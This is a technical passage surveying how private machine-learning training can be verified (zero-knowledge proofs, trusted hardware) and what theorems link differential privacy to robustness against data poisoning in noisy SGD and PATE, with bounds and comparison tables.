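Audits can catch careless mistakes but can't rule out deliberate cheating. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proved this for auditors who can only submit datasets and inspect the resulting models. A dishonest training program can keep the data private unless the dataset contains a valid digital signature, in which case it reveals the data. Producing such a signature requires a secret key, so under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient auditor could find the hidden behaviour.

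A zero-knowledge proof gives an auditor stronger evidence that a computation followed stated rules, without revealing the data or the model. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies this to noisy SGD. The trainer first commits to the dataset and can't change it later. The trainer and the auditor then each contribute a random value, and the two values determine the seed for the batches and the noise. The trainer can't choose the seed, and the auditor never learns it. Finally, the trainer proves that every gradient, clipping operation, noise value and update was correct.

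Shamsabadi and colleagues trained only logistic regression, on features from a fixed or publicly trained extractor. On CIFAR-10, a model with 91% accuracy and $\varepsilon=0.55$ took about 100 hours, and one with 80% accuracy and $\varepsilon=0.18$ took four. Their system shuffled the data but computed $\varepsilon$ as if it had sampled independently, so its certificates have the gap described above. They write that independent sampling would add almost no overhead.

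Bell and colleagues reduced the computation needed for a proof by changing the training algorithm. For convex losses, they showed that a verifier needs to check only that each solution in a short series is close to optimal and that the trainer added the right noise. The verifier doesn't need to check how the trainer found the solutions, so there are no batches to verify. A proof for logistic regression on data the size of MNIST took about three hours on a laptop. The method doesn't cover deep networks, except for fine-tuning the last layer.

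*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) scaled to ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million parameters. The system proves each training step and folds the proofs into a single proof of about 4 kilobytes, which takes a few milliseconds to check. Producing the proof takes about 8.4 seconds per training example on one processor core, so a single pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would take almost five days.

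The proof's published steps show that every record in a batch belongs to the committed dataset, but not that the random seed selected the batch, so a cautious verifier shouldn't count on amplification by subsampling. The trainer also generates the seed alone and could try many before committing to one. The paper proposes using public randomness to reduce this risk. It describes privacy accounting as part of the proof, but acknowledges among its limitations that the accounting and the choice of settings are not certified.

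Ge and colleagues replaced most of the cryptography with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which program it is running. This environment keeps the random seed and the model, adds the noise, and checks the gradients computed on ordinary graphics processors by recomputing a random sample of them. If it checks 5% of steps, for example, it has a 92% chance of catching a trainer who blatantly cheats on 50 steps, but only a 23% chance of catching one who cheats on five.

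| System | What it checks | Largest model | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | Every step of noisy SGD, with shuffled batches | Logistic regression on extracted features | About 100 hours for the best CIFAR-10 model |
| Bell and colleagues | Near-optimal solutions and added noise | Logistic regression with 784 inputs | About 3 hours at MNIST scale |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | Every step, but not the random choice of batches | ResNet-18, 11.2 million parameters | About 8.4 seconds per example |
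| Ge and colleagues | A random sample of gradient computations | GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned with LoRA | 4.4% to 14.9% more time than ordinary private training |

The last system has low overhead but a weaker guarantee. Ge and colleagues tolerate cheating on fewer than 50 steps because, in their experiments, manipulating 50 steps raised performance by less than one point on all but one task and didn't measurably increase membership leakage. But those attacks aimed to make the model more accurate. Under the paper's worst-case formula, a trainer who used the same steps to expose one person could multiply $\varepsilon$ by hundreds. Users also have to trust the maker of the processor.

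All four systems deal with training a single model. A proof for PATE would need far fewer noise values than one for noisy SGD. Labelling 1,000 examples with ten possible labels takes 10,000 noise values, while noisy SGD needs one per parameter at every step. Proving that each teacher trained only on its own share of the records would be the harder task.

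## What a proof of robustness during training must state

A proof of honest execution shows only that the trainer followed the algorithm. Showing that the algorithm withstands an attacker requires a separate theorem, and the existing theorems are hard to combine because they assume different attackers. Ma and colleagues allow the attacker to change the data only once, before training. The adaptive privacy proof for noisy SGD allows changes before every step, but it protects only Jane Smith's privacy. Nobody can prove or refute the claim that an algorithm is "rather resilient" until someone specifies one attacker and what that attacker must fail to do.

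### One game for both methods

Cryptographers usually state such claims as a game between an attacker and an honest party. Here the honest party is the data's owner, who runs noisy SGD or PATE exactly as specified:

1. The owner flips a secret coin to decide whether Jane's record joins the other private records.
2. Training runs in rounds. In noisy SGD, each round is one update. In PATE, the first round trains the teachers, each later round labels one public example, and the last round trains the student.
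3. Before each round, the attacker sees a stated part of what earlier rounds produced. It may then rewrite up to $k$ private records, though not Jane's. In PATE it may also choose the next public example, but rewriting private records after the first round achieves nothing, because the teachers have finished training.
4. The owner draws fresh randomness and runs the round.
5. At the end, the attacker receives the final model and guesses the coin. It also names an input and the label it wants the model to give.

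For privacy, a theorem must show that everything the attacker sees, taken together, is differentially private with respect to Jane's record. This limits how reliably any attacker can guess how the coin landed.

Integrity must be measured differently, because every model makes mistakes and an attacker can look for them without altering anything. Let $w$ be the probability that the final model gives the named input the wanted label, and let $w_0$ be the same probability when the owner secretly discards all the attacker's changes. A theorem about tampering has the form $w\le F_k(w_0)$ for some function $F_k$, and group privacy provides such a function. But if an attacker who only observes training can find an input to which 95% of clean models give the wanted label, $w_0$ is already 0.95 and no theorem of this form helps. Limiting the harm from observation alone would require a separate bound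 on $w_0$, which differential privacy doesn't provide.

The theorem must also state how $k$ compares with the size of the dataset and when the attacker learns the random choices. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies an attacker who knows the target input and may replace $k$ of $n$ training records. For problems that a learner can solve perfectly from enough clean data, learning remains possible if $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $k$ is a fixed share of $n$, the attacker can push the expected error towards 100% on some of these problems.

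Gao and colleagues showed that when the attacker must act before the learner makes its random choices, the learner can resist poisoning by training on a random sample of $\sqrt{n/k}$ records. With 50 poisoned records out of 50,000, the sample has about 32 records and contains a poisoned one at most 3.2% of the time. Unlike the certificates for noisy SGD, this guarantee covers a single released model. But 32 records are rarely enough to train a useful network, and an attacker who discovers during training which records were sampled can rewrite them.

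### General theorems linking privacy and robustness

A single extreme value can move the average of a dataset as far as an attacker likes, but it hardly moves the median. Dwork and Lei (2009) observed in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* that private algorithms also have to limit the influence of each record, so robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones. Their method, propose-test-release, proposes a limit on how far one record could move the estimate, then tests privately whether the data are safely within that limit. Only if they are does it release the estimate, with noise scaled to the limit.

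They also noticed that private algorithms are to some extent robust. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, made this a general theorem. Suppose a private algorithm produces a bad output with probability at most $\beta$ on clean data. If an attacker who has seen the whole dataset changes $k$ records, the probability of a bad output is at most about

$$e^{k\varepsilon}(\beta+k\delta).$$

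This is group privacy again, and it applies to noisy SGD and PATE because it assumes only privacy. But it requires a very small $\beta$. Suppose the attacker changes 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and $\varepsilon=1$. To keep the failure rate below 1%, $\beta$ would have to be below about $10^{-219}$ and $\delta$ even smaller, whereas trainers commonly use $\delta=10^{-5}$.

Failure rates this small are realistic on large datasets for basic statistical problems, such as estimating the mean of a Gaussian, and Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private algorithms often achieve them. Even for these problems, a small $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Georgiev and Hopkins compare private algorithms for estimating a mean with few non-zero coordinates, and their theorem shows that three slow algorithms are robust but doesn't show this for two fast ones, which need too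 much extra data to make failure rare enough. No comparable bound on the failure rate exists for training a large network. Training repeatedly until a run succeeds wouldn't provide one, because each run uses up privacy budget.

*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) connects robustness and privacy in both directions. A private estimator tolerates roughly $1/\varepsilon$ corrupted records, in line with group privacy. In the other direction, the paper gives a method for making any robust estimator private. Let $\ell(t)$ be the smallest number of record changes that would make the estimator output $t$. The private version outputs $t$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\ell(t)/2}$. Changing one record changes $\ell(t)$ by at most 1, so each weight and the sum of the weights change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The probability of any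 output therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

The private version is accurate because it favours outputs that a few changes could produce, and a robust estimator keeps all of those close to the truth. For this to work, the robust estimator must tolerate about

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(d\,\log\!\left(\frac Ra+1\right)+\log\frac1\beta\right)$$

corrupted records, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $R$ the largest allowed length of the estimate and $a$ the desired precision. With $R/a=100$, $\beta=1\%$ and $\varepsilon=1$, estimating a single number requires tolerance of 19 corrupted records. For the 11.2 million parameters of ResNet-18, the requirement is about 103 million records, some two thousand times as many as CIFAR-10 contains.

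Asi and colleagues proved that, in low dimensions, the best private and the best robust estimators have essentially the same error. That equivalence does not hold for large networks, and computing $\ell(t)$ would require searching through altered datasets and retraining on each. The recipe also produces a new algorithm, so applying it would not prove that noisy SGD or PATE is robust.

Work from 2026 has extended these links, but not to the training of a large network by either method. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses the step from robustness to privacy to design private estimators, and the reverse step to show what efficient private algorithms cannot do. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines generalisation error, the gap between a model's error on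 its training data and on new data. It considers distributed training in which some participants are dishonest and privacy noise protects each participant's data. More noise widens the gap when the noise is weak and narrows it when the noise is strong. A model with a narrow gap can still do badly on both kinds of data or contain a backdoor.

### When the attacker rewrites its records during training

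The certificates for noisy SGD in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* assume that the attacker changes the dataset once. The same bounds hold if the attacker rewrites its records after every update, and the argument is similar to the adaptive privacy proof.

Suppose the attacker has inserted $k$ records, and let $h$ be everything that training has released so far. Let $Q_t(\cdot|h)$ be the distribution of the next noisy gradient sum without the inserted records, and $P_t(\cdot|h)$ its distribution with them, after the attacker has chosen their contents in response to $h$. Both sums start from the same parameters and include the same honest records, so they differ only by the clipped gradients of the inserted ones. The bound for one step holds for all parameters and all possible contents, so it covers whatever the attacker chose. Multiplying out the steps as in the privacy proof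 gives

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,\max_h D_\alpha\bigl(P_t(\cdot|h)\,\|\,Q_t(\cdot|h)\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{T\alpha k^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

when every step uses the whole dataset. Random batches lower each term, and the argument works equally well for the more precise privacy profiles behind the certificates.

The limit on poisoned records applies only to the number present at any one time. The earlier certificate of about 26 records, for a 90–10 split at the CIFAR-10 settings, still holds if the attacker reads all 3,125 updates and replaces its 26 records before every step, for a total of 81,250 different poisoned records.

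The attacker must commit to its changes before the trainer draws each batch. If it could see each batch first and then place a record in it, that record would take part in every step, and its largest possible effect on the whole run would rise from 0.048 to about 18.6 standard deviations of the noise. The certificate would then no longer hold.

Integrity requires only that the attacker can't predict the noise, which is a weaker condition than privacy's requirement that the noise stay secret forever. A theorem that makes the same assumption for both is therefore assuming more than integrity needs. Suppose the owner published the noise from each step as soon as the step was over. The privacy guarantee would fail, but an attacker who fixed its target before training would still face the same integrity bound, because the noise in the next step is independent of everything published so far.

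### What is missing for one released model

The Gaussian version of group privacy does limit what poisoned records can do to a single run of noisy SGD, but the owner can't use it without knowing $w_0$. To promise that ten poisoned records succeed at most 1% of the time, the owner would have to show that $w_0$ is no higher than this:

| Privacy of the run | Largest $w_0$ allowed | Clean runs needed to confirm it |
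| --- | --- | --- |
| $\varepsilon\approx0.16$ | 0.25% | About 1,200 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 1 in 4 million | About 12 million |
| $\varepsilon=8$ | About $10^{-80}$ | Impossible |

The last column assumes that the attack succeeds in none of the clean runs and that the owner wants 95% confidence. It also assumes the owner has clean data and knows the attacker's target and trigger. An owner who doesn't know the trigger would have to bound the chance that at least one allowed trigger works. For ordinary networks, that chance may be close to 100% even without poisoning, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image often make them misclassify it.

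More precise privacy accounting can't close this gap. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* shows that its certificate for noisy SGD is the best possible for any method that treats the network as a black box. A guarantee for one released model therefore has to use facts about that model or its training run. Sosnin and colleagues do this, but their method works poorly on long runs.

### From PATE's labels to its student

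In PATE, poisoned private records can affect the student only by changing labels. Counting the labels that are likely to change bounds this effect better than group privacy does. If 35 teachers switch their votes on 1,000 examples, they can shift the noisy counts, taken together, by up to 39 standard deviations at $\sigma=40$, and the group privacy bound is already useless at much smaller shifts.

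Suppose the leading label is ahead by 140 votes on each of 1,000 public examples, as in a 180–40 split. At $\sigma=40$, the noise would give about 7 of them the runner-up label. If 35 teachers switch from the leader to the runner-up on every example, the gap falls to 70 votes and about 108 labels would be wrong. This calculation only counts wrong labels, and PATE's privacy proof doesn't bound how much 108 of them can change the student model.

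Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning*, supply part of the answer for problems with two labels. They compare the student with the best model of the same type, and assume that the student fits its labels as closely as any model of that type can. Let $p$ be the share of the $m$ labels that disagree with the best model. The student fits the labels at least as well as the best model does, so it too disagrees with at most a share $p$ of them. The student and the best model can then disagree with each other on at most a share $2p$ of the public examples. Moving from those examples to new ones from the same source at most doubles this share and adds a term for the limited number of examples:

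$$\text{student's error}-\text{best model's error}\;\le\;4p+\frac{5\,(d+\log(4/\gamma))}{m}.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models of this type can label in every possible way.

For a very simple student with VC dimension $d=10$, $m=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the last term is about 7%. If the true labels lead the vote, the bound allows about 10 percentage points of extra error with 7 wrong labels. With 108 wrong labels, it allows about 50 points, which is no better than guessing between two labels. The last term alone exceeds 100% once $d$ reaches about 200, and a large neural network has a far higher VC dimension.

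The bound also assumes that the public examples are drawn independently from the same source as future inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses or alters those examples. It doesn't guarantee that the teachers' majority is right even without an attack. Liu, Zhu and colleagues give an example with four equally likely inputs and three possible rules for teachers to learn, each wrong on half the inputs. When many teachers vote, the majority is wrong on three of the four inputs.

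Even a strong bound on average error would not rule out a backdoor. Suppose 2% of the public images carry a trigger and the attacker makes all of their labels wrong, while every other label is right. Then $p$ is 2%, and the bound permits 15 percentage points of extra error, more than enough for the student to misclassify every image with the trigger.

The missing theorem would bound how much the student's answer to a specific input can change when a stated number of labels are wrong. Levine and Feizi's certificates against changed labels suggest a way to prove such a bound. The owner could divide the labels among many students, let all of them learn from the unlabelled images, and release their combined vote. Unlike a vote over many runs of noisy SGD, this would not weaken privacy, because the students use only labels that the privacy guarantee already covers. But half of Levine and Feizi's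 CIFAR-10 predictions withstood only 0.8% wrong labels, whereas the example above has 11%. To tolerate that many, the method would need teachers that agree more strongly or students that can learn from far fewer labels.

### Which cases have a theorem

The table applies the game to both methods. Every entry assumes the owner runs the algorithm honestly. An entry of "none" means no known theorem gives a useful guarantee for a large network.

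| What the attacker does | Noisy SGD, privacy | Noisy SGD, integrity | PATE, privacy | PATE, integrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the released updates or labels | Composition over updates | None | Composition over labels | None |
| Alters $k$ private records before training | Definition of differential privacy | Group privacy for a few records; certificates for a vote over many runs | Each record affects one vote per label | Half the vote gap for each most probable label; none for the student |
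| Rewrites $k$ private records after each round | Adaptive composition | Same bounds as for changes before training | No further effect once the teachers are trained | No further effect once the teachers are trained |
| Alters the public data or the publicly trained starting model | Same bound for the private records | None | Same bound for the private records | None |
| Learns the noise after each round | Guarantee fails | Same bounds, for a target fixed in advance | Guarantee fails | Same bounds for the labels, if the public examples are fixed in advance; none for the student |
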